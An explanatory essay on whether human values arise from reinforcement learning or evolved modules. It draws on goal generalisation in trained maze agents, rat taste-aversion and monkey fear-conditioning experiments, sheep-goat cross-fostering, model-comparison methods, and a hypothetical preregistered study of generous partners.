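*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a reward history predicts later choices. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

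The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Object scores estimated from some of an agent's choices predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Features from the first round of training kept their value after the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

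Brown and Young reproduced these patterns with a simple learning model inspired by work on animal conditioning. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, training continues until the goal object is worth 2, and the two features share any increase equally.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
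| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, red is already worth 1 when the red ring first appears. Only 1 more unit is needed, so the ring gets half a unit. The rats in the blocking experiments learned little about the visual cue for a similar reason. This agent should prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its most recent rewards were for a ring.

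The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It allows some features to matter more than others, and shape generally mattered more than colour. After Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last round did worse, but one that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well as the full model, so order accounted for little of the variation.

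Turner doubted that anyone could make this kind of prediction about people. It worked here because the objects had few features and the researchers knew every reward. Even among artificial agents, Brown and Young used only one kind of network and trained each agent with a single seed, although different seeds had produced different preferences in the earlier study. Their results also don't particularly support shards over a utility function. A utility model would assume a fixed score for each object, and averaging over 100 mazes for each pair would hide any effect of distance.

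### From networks to people

The maze network shows that one simple reward can produce several influences on behaviour, including an attraction to a place that brought no reward in itself. Each influence therefore doesn't need its own innate mechanism. The result doesn't show that people's values arise the same way, because motives that depend on the situation could also come from many evolved modules.

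Suppose someone thought the probability that people would have context-dependent values was 0.9 if modules produced values, but 0.3 if reinforcement did. The fact that people do have such values would then favour modules by three to one. Because of the network, this person might raise the second probability to 0.9, which would make the ratio 1. They would then have one less reason to doubt reinforcement, but no reason to prefer it to modules.

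The network also differs greatly from a child. It began with random connections, so it can't help show whether the cortex does too. It had one reward, no memory of the previous moment, and no parents or friends. It also had no body, so bodily needs couldn't change its goals the way salt deprivation changed what the rats wanted. A child has hunger, pain and perhaps dozens of social drives, and learns while its brain is still growing.

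Some of the mouse's behaviour may come more from the type of network than from its rewards. A convolutional network like this one processes an image in small neighbouring patches, so things close together in the picture can affect each other early in the processing. The reader who correctly guessed that straight-line distance would matter based the guess partly on this design. Training a different type of network on the same mazes would help show whether the effect of distance comes from the reward history.

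Researchers could make agents more like people by giving them bodily needs and social rewards. But they would have to decide which rewards to include, and Byrnes, Pope and Turner, and the evolutionary psychologists disagree about that. An agent with an innate reward for smiles may well develop something like friendship, but this wouldn't show that human babies have the same reward.

Agents may be more useful for checking the tests themselves. One team could build some agents that learn everything from a single reward and others with a built-in mechanism for, say, favouring whichever agent they grew up with. A second team would try to tell the two kinds apart from their behaviour alone. If a test failed on agents whose design is known, researchers would have little reason to trust it on people.

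## Which experiments make the theories disagree?

A good way to make the theories predict different results is to vary what an animal or person experiences independently of the kind of cue that comes with it. Researchers test every combination (a factorial design) and check whether the effect of one factor depends on the other (an interaction). The sibling study had roughly this form, since years of living together mattered only for people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn. Families determined who had which experience in that study, but in animal experiments researchers can assign the experiences.

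Suppose thirsty rats drink sweet water while a light flashes, and then either fall ill or get a shock. A simple learning theory might say that a cue becomes more unpleasant the more noticeable it is and the worse the event that follows:

aversion to a cue = noticeability of the cue × strength of the event

With invented values of 0.8 for the taste, 0.4 for the light, 1.0 for illness and 0.7 for shock, the theory predicts these aversions:

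| Event | Aversion to the taste | Aversion to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Shock | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Even this theory predicts a small interaction, because the gap in aversion between taste and light is 0.40 after illness and 0.28 after shock. But it always predicts twice as much aversion to the taste as to the light, however strong the illness and shock are, so it can't explain rats that avoid the taste more after illness and the light more after shock.

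### Taste, light, illness and shock

*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) reports an experiment of this kind. Rats licked a spout that gave saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The researchers made some of the rats ill with lithium or radiation and shocked the feet of others. After several such trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats made ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

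*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) explains that this reversal refuted the assumption, common among learning theorists at the time, that any cue can be linked to any outcome equally well. The reversal can't be explained by tastes being more noticeable to rats, because the shocked rats would then have avoided the taste too. Nor can it be explained by illness being a stronger punishment than shock.

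That assumption matters for human values because shard theory relies on credit assignment. The rats tasted the saccharin, saw the light and heard the noise at the same moment, yet illness mostly changed their response to the taste. So credit assignment must favour some pairings over others. This is compatible with shard theory if innate long-range connections carry signals from the gut mainly to areas that deal with taste, since Pope and Turner assume only that local wiring is learned. It fits Byrnes's theory more easily, because he allows different learning rules in different parts of the brain. The experiment rules out any version of either theory in which credit assignment treats all cues alike.

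### Could earlier experience explain the rats' behaviour?

The original experiment had no control groups, and critics proposed an explanation that didn't require rats to link the cue with the event. Illness might make rats wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make them wary of sights and sounds. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but fade quickly. A shock made rats avoid unfamiliar lights and noises if it came just before the test, but not if it came five minutes earlier. Illness made them avoid saccharin 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not six hours after.

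Miller and Domjan then gave every trained rat both illness and shock, but only one of them followed a cue. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and straight afterwards got either a shock or lithium, which made it ill. The next day, it got the other without the cue. Other rats got harmless salt-water injections on both days. On day six, the trained rats hardly drank if the spout produced a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. Rats trained with the other two combinations showed no sign of learning. General wariness can't explain this difference, because all the trained rats had been both ill and shocked.

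Another objection is that the selectivity could be a product of experience, because adult rats have already learned which things go together. Every meal has a taste and then an effect on the stomach, while sights and sounds more often come before something touches the skin. Gemberling, Domjan and Amsel (1980) tested this objection in *Aversion learning in 5-day-old rats*, using pups whose eyes and ears had not yet opened and the feel of a cardboard floor instead of a light. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock made them avoid cardboard but not saccharin.

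Gemberling and Domjan later found the same pattern in one-day-old pups. An explanation based on experience would require the pups to have learned it in the womb, which Domjan thinks is less plausible than a genetic explanation.

The results from newborn pups are also hard to reconcile with a simple evolutionary account. Adult rats can learn to avoid a taste even if they fall ill hours later, which is useful because poisons act slowly. One-day-old pups already linked taste with illness selectively, but they learned only if the lithium came immediately after the taste, not 30 minutes later. The ability to learn across a delay developed later, at about the same ages as other forms of working memory, whereas a poison-avoidance module might be expected to include it from the start.

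Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen studies have tested all four combinations of cue and event, which is few for such a famous result. His own laboratory published five of them, and those five had good controls.

Experiments with lights and tones show how easily researchers can misidentify what makes learning selective. When pigeons pressed a pedal for food during a combined tone and light, they relied mainly on the light. When pressing prevented a shock, they relied mainly on the tone. This suggested that animals link food with sights and shock with sounds. *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations" Biological Constraint on Learning* (Weiss and Panlilio, 2015) reviews experiments that count against this explanation. In one comparison, two groups of animals avoided shock in exactly the same way while the tone and light were on, but had different experiences while they were off. The animals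 relied on the tone if the period with both cues was worse than the period without them, and on the light if it was better. Training with the weaker cue alone could also overcome the preference. There seems to be an innate bias, but it depends on whether a situation is better or worse than the alternative, so a module theorist who had specified "food" and "shock" as the inputs would have been wrong.

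### The same fright at a snake and a flower

Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory are usually not afraid of snakes, but most quickly develop a lasting fear after watching a monkey from the wild panic at one. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear flowers in the same way.

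A live demonstration would have been unfair because a monkey wouldn't show fear of flowers. Cook and Mineka instead filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the film so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a smaller toy snake or to artificial flowers. In their first experiment, 22 laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions and saw about 144 minutes of fear.

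To measure fear before and after the films, the researchers placed a toy snake or flowers in front of a piece of food. They timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object and counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Monkeys that had watched the snake films took longer to reach over the snake and showed more distress than before. Those that had watched the flower films reached over the flowers as quickly and calmly as before.

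In a second experiment with 20 monkeys, one group saw the filmed monkey panic at a toy crocodile and stay calm with a toy rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. Only the first group became afraid, and only of the crocodile. If being upset by the film were enough to make a monkey fear the crocodile, the second group should have feared it too.

In experiments published in 1990, Cook and Mineka had also tested whether monkeys fail to notice flowers. Monkeys learned about as quickly when the filmed flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did. So they could learn about flowers, but apparently not from another monkey's fear. Earlier experience can't explain the difference either, because the laboratory monkeys had never encountered snakes, flowers, crocodiles or rabbits.

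Other kinds of experience are harder to exclude. The monkeys in the first experiment were between 4 and 11 years old, and might have had an unpleasant encounter with something snake-like, such as a keeper's hose. Another weakness is that the filmed monkeys were actually looking at snakes. If monkeys react to a snake with particular movements, those movements might fit a toy snake on the screen better than a flower. Cook and Mineka report that monkeys behave similarly towards crocodiles, which slightly weakens this objection. A better check would be to film a monkey that had been taught to fear flowers with mild shocks.

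The evolutionary explanation also needs its own evidence. Cook and Mineka acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of snakes preying on rhesus monkeys, and even less of crocodiles doing so. They suggest testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes, which should not show the bias. They also suggest testing whether monkeys learn to fear turtles, which resemble other reptiles but never hunted monkeys. If monkeys learned to fear turtles just as easily, the bias would probably be towards a general reptilian appearance.

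These monkeys apparently inherited a readiness to learn a fear of snakes, but they did not inherit the fear itself. They still had to watch a frightened monkey before they feared snakes. Tooby and Cosmides would call this readiness a module that experience calibrates. Byrnes could explain it with a crude snake detector in the brainstem that guides what the amygdala learns. The experiment counts against accounts without any such innate preparation, but it doesn't favour either of these explanations over the other.

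### Fear learning in people

The evidence from people is weaker. In a typical experiment, volunteers see pictures of snakes and flowers, with a mild shock after some of them, while electrodes measure the sweat on their skin. According to Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015), learned responses to snakes or angry faces have tended to persist after the shocks stop, whereas those to flowers or happy faces fade quickly. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, combined such findings with the monkey experiments and proposed that people have an evolved fear module, centred on the amygdala, that responds automatically to ancient dangers and is relatively hard to control by thinking.

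Adults have heard a lot about snakes, so slower fading could come from what they have learned. Sweating may also show only that a picture caught their attention. Cook and Mineka raised both problems and cited a 1987 review that had found several failures to replicate the effect. In 2018, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed the experiments with animal pictures and questioned whether the effect was reliable.

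Results from children aged 6 to 11 fit the evolutionary account less well than the monkey results do. In *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013) showed children pictures of flowers, caterpillars, snakes and other things, sometimes together with frightened faces. The children became more afraid of the things shown with the faces, and mostly learned to fear flowers about as well as snakes. Perhaps children trust adults to tell them what is dangerous, in which case cultural learning can override an evolved bias. But the children only reported a little more fear of a flower in a picture, which is a much weaker reaction than refusing to reach past one for food.

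### Lambs raised by goats

The rat and monkey experiments varied the kind of cue. Cross-fostering, in which researchers give newborns to another mother, instead separates the genes an animal inherits from the family it grows up in. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, cross-fostered sheep and goats, two species whose mothers bond closely with their young. Goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*.

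The sheep and goats all lived in mixed groups, so the fostered young saw plenty of their own species. When the fostered males matured and could choose between tethered sheep and goats, they almost always chose to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species (Kendrick, 2002, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*). Fostered females also shifted towards that species, but less strongly. Animals raised by their own mothers in the same mixed groups chose only their own species, so living with the other species was not enough to produce the change.

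The mother mattered far more than other companions. The effect was no weaker in fostered animals that grew up with a sibling of their own species, and no stronger in those that had a sibling of the foster species.

The researchers then kept the fostered animals with only their own species for three years. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences*, a longer report from 2001, describes the results. Within one or two years, the females were mating only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in the other. The males' preferences hardly changed.

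This refutes the idea that sheep and goats inherit a fixed picture of a suitable mate. Fostered lambs also played and groomed more like goats, but they still climbed, browsed on shrubs, called and fought like other sheep. If lambs simply copied whoever raised them, those habits should have become goat-like too.

A reinforcement theorist can explain the males' choices by the milk, warmth and company that came with the mother's face, but then has to explain why three years of other company changed the females' preferences and not the males'. The males' lack of change is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that learning generally continues throughout life, unless it can stop early for some values. An evolutionary psychologist can say that males have a mechanism that bases their mate preference on their mother and then stops learning, but would need to have predicted this before seeing the result.

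In *MHC-disassortative mating preferences reversed by cross-fostering*, Penn and Potts (1998) studied house mice, which prefer mates that differ from them in certain immune genes and can detect these differences by smell. Cross-fostering reversed the preference, apparently because mice learn the smell of the family that raises them and avoid it in a mate. Male lambs raised by goats instead become more attracted to goats. Parental care is presumably rewarding in both cases, so reward alone doesn't explain why its effect on mating is opposite in the two species. The explanation also requires some innate difference in how they use what they learn.

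### Telling models apart on one set of data

When results are less clear-cut than Garcia and Koelling's, as most are, researchers turn each theory into a mathematical model and see which best fits what the participants did. They can pick the wrong model this way, even with plenty of data. In 2019 Robert Wilson and Anne Collins recommended a series of checks, most of which researchers can do before they recruit anyone.

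Researchers first simulate the choices people would make in the planned experiment if they behaved exactly as each model predicts. If two models produce choices that look the same, the experiment can't distinguish between them and needs a new design.

The next check, parameter recovery, is to fit each model to its own simulated choices and see whether the fit returns the numbers that produced them. Suppose a model has a learning rate α and a consistency β, which determines how reliably a person chooses the option with the higher value:

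probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

Suppose Ann has a learning rate (α) of 0.2 and a choice consistency (β) of 5. Ben learns faster but chooses less consistently, with α = 0.5 and β = 2. Each has received one reward of 1 from an option, and the alternative is worth nothing. The rewarded option now has a stored value of 0.2 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Multiplying the difference in value between the options by β gives 1 for both, so each chooses the rewarded option with a probability of 0.73. An experiment that stopped here could not show who learned faster. After ten rewards, the probabilities are 0.99 for Ann and 0.88 for Ben, so a longer experiment could distinguish them.

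Model recovery applies the same idea to whole models. Researchers simulate data from each model, fit all the models to every data set, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best. The invented results below are for two models, one in which all cues are alike and one in which learning is selective.

| Model that produced the data | Equal-cue model fits best | Selective model fits best |
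|---|---|---|
| Equal cues | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Selective learning | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

With these numbers, a win for the selective model would be strong evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of 12 (60 to 5). A win for the equal-cue model would be weaker evidence for that model, with a ratio of about 2.4 (95 to 40). The imbalance could arise because the selective model has more adjustable parameters, which the comparison penalises. Researchers who skipped this check might treat both results as equally convincing.

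Finally, researchers can fit the models to some situations and predict behaviour in others. It is better to leave out a whole kind of situation, such as a new taste or a different punishment, than random trials, which are nearly identical to the remaining ones and so make the test too easy. The model that predicts best should also reproduce the main patterns in the real data when researchers simulate it, because the best of several models can still be a bad one.

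### A study of generous partners

Researchers can't assign people mothers or make them ill, but they can introduce people to new acquaintances and control their experiences with those acquaintances. The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it.

About 200 adults play an online game over two weeks with four partners, whom they know only by a nickname and a symbol. The partners are real people who made their decisions earlier. In every round, one partner gives the participant points worth a small amount of money. Giving cost the partner nothing in some rounds and 4 points in others. Participants are told that the researchers selected the rounds. They meet each partner equally often, and nobody loses money or gets hurt.

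| Partner | Participant receives | Partner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 8 points | Nothing |
| Birch | 5 points | Nothing |
| Cedar | 8 points | 4 points |
| Dale | 5 points | 4 points |

Cedar brings the participant more reward than Dale, but Dale shows more concern for the participant. Tooby and Cosmides would measure this concern by the welfare trade-off ratio, the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare. Cedar gave up 4 points to provide 8, so Cedar's weight on the participant must be at least 4/8, or 0.5. Dale gave up 4 to provide only 5, which requires a weight of at least 0.8. If an evolved mechanism estimates this weight and adjusts how much the participant cares in return, the participant should care more about Dale than about Cedar.

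To include cultural learning, the experiment also shows half of the participants recordings of other players being especially kind to Birch, the partner there is least reason to favor.

Two weeks after the last game, participants can do a boring counting task that earns money for one partner at a time. They earn nothing themselves, and the partner will never know who helped. The researchers record how many minutes each participant works for each partner. Because the task is new and brings participants no reward, it tests whether their values have changed, not just their tactics.

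| Account | Expected order of help | Effect of seeing others favour Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory with only simple rewards | Ash and Cedar equal, then Birch and Dale equal | Little or none |
| Byrnes's account, with an innate reward for being cared about | Cedar above Ash, and Dale above Birch | Some, if participants like the other players |
| An evolved mechanism for estimating concern | Dale, then Cedar, then Ash and Birch | Little or none |
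| Cultural learning | No strong order without the recordings | Birch moves to the top |
| Repetition alone | All four equal | None |

Comparing Cedar with Dale is the most informative, because simple reward and the evolved mechanism predict opposite results. Byrnes's account makes no definite prediction until someone specifies how much being cared about counts relative to points. If it counts enough, his account could predict the same order as the evolved mechanism.

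The sample size depends on how much people vary. Suppose the difference between the minutes someone works for Cedar and for Dale has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1 minute at the usual 5% significance threshold. They need about 7.84 × 5² / 1² = 196 people.

A shard theorist could still explain a preference for Dale. Adults have met many people who made sacrifices for them, and these people often went on to be good friends, so Dale might activate values that participants acquired long ago. Gemberling and colleagues answered this objection by testing five-day-old rats. Newborn babies can't play this game, but a simpler version might work with children of four, seven and ten. If the preference comes from experience, it should be stronger in children who have more experience of generous friends, even among children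 of the same age.

### Writing the predictions down

The table would be much less useful if the researchers had filled it in after seeing the results. Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before collecting data, with their predictions, sample size, analyses and rules for excluding participants. Without a plan, they can easily try several analyses and report whichever one worked. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tries ten independent analyses at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, so disappointing results get published too.

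Researchers can preregister a prediction that is vague or that their rivals never made. For example, an evolutionary psychologist could write down shard theory's predictions and choose a version of the theory that is easy to refute. Adversarial collaborations reduce this problem because supporters of rival theories design the study together and agree on what each theory predicts. Ideally, other people collect the data.

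Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions before an experiment whose main results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. One theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it through a network that includes the front of the cortex. The other places consciousness mainly in a highly interconnected region at the back. The predictions covered where brain activity would occur and how long it would last. Laboratories that supported neither theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

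Both theories made some correct predictions and some wrong ones. The broadcast theory predicted a second burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and the researchers mostly didn't find it. The rival theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, and they didn't. Supporters of each theory kept it and gave reasons why the failures were not decisive, but they could no longer deny that it had made the failed predictions.

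Pope and Turner, Byrnes, and an evolutionary psychologist could treat the study of generous partners in the same way. Before the first game, Byrnes would have to assign a number to the reward for being cared about, Pope and Turner to say whether their short list of rewards includes it, and the evolutionary psychologist to say whether a preference for Cedar over Dale would count against the proposed mechanism. Two of the three sides may well expect the same result, in which case they would need a different experiment.
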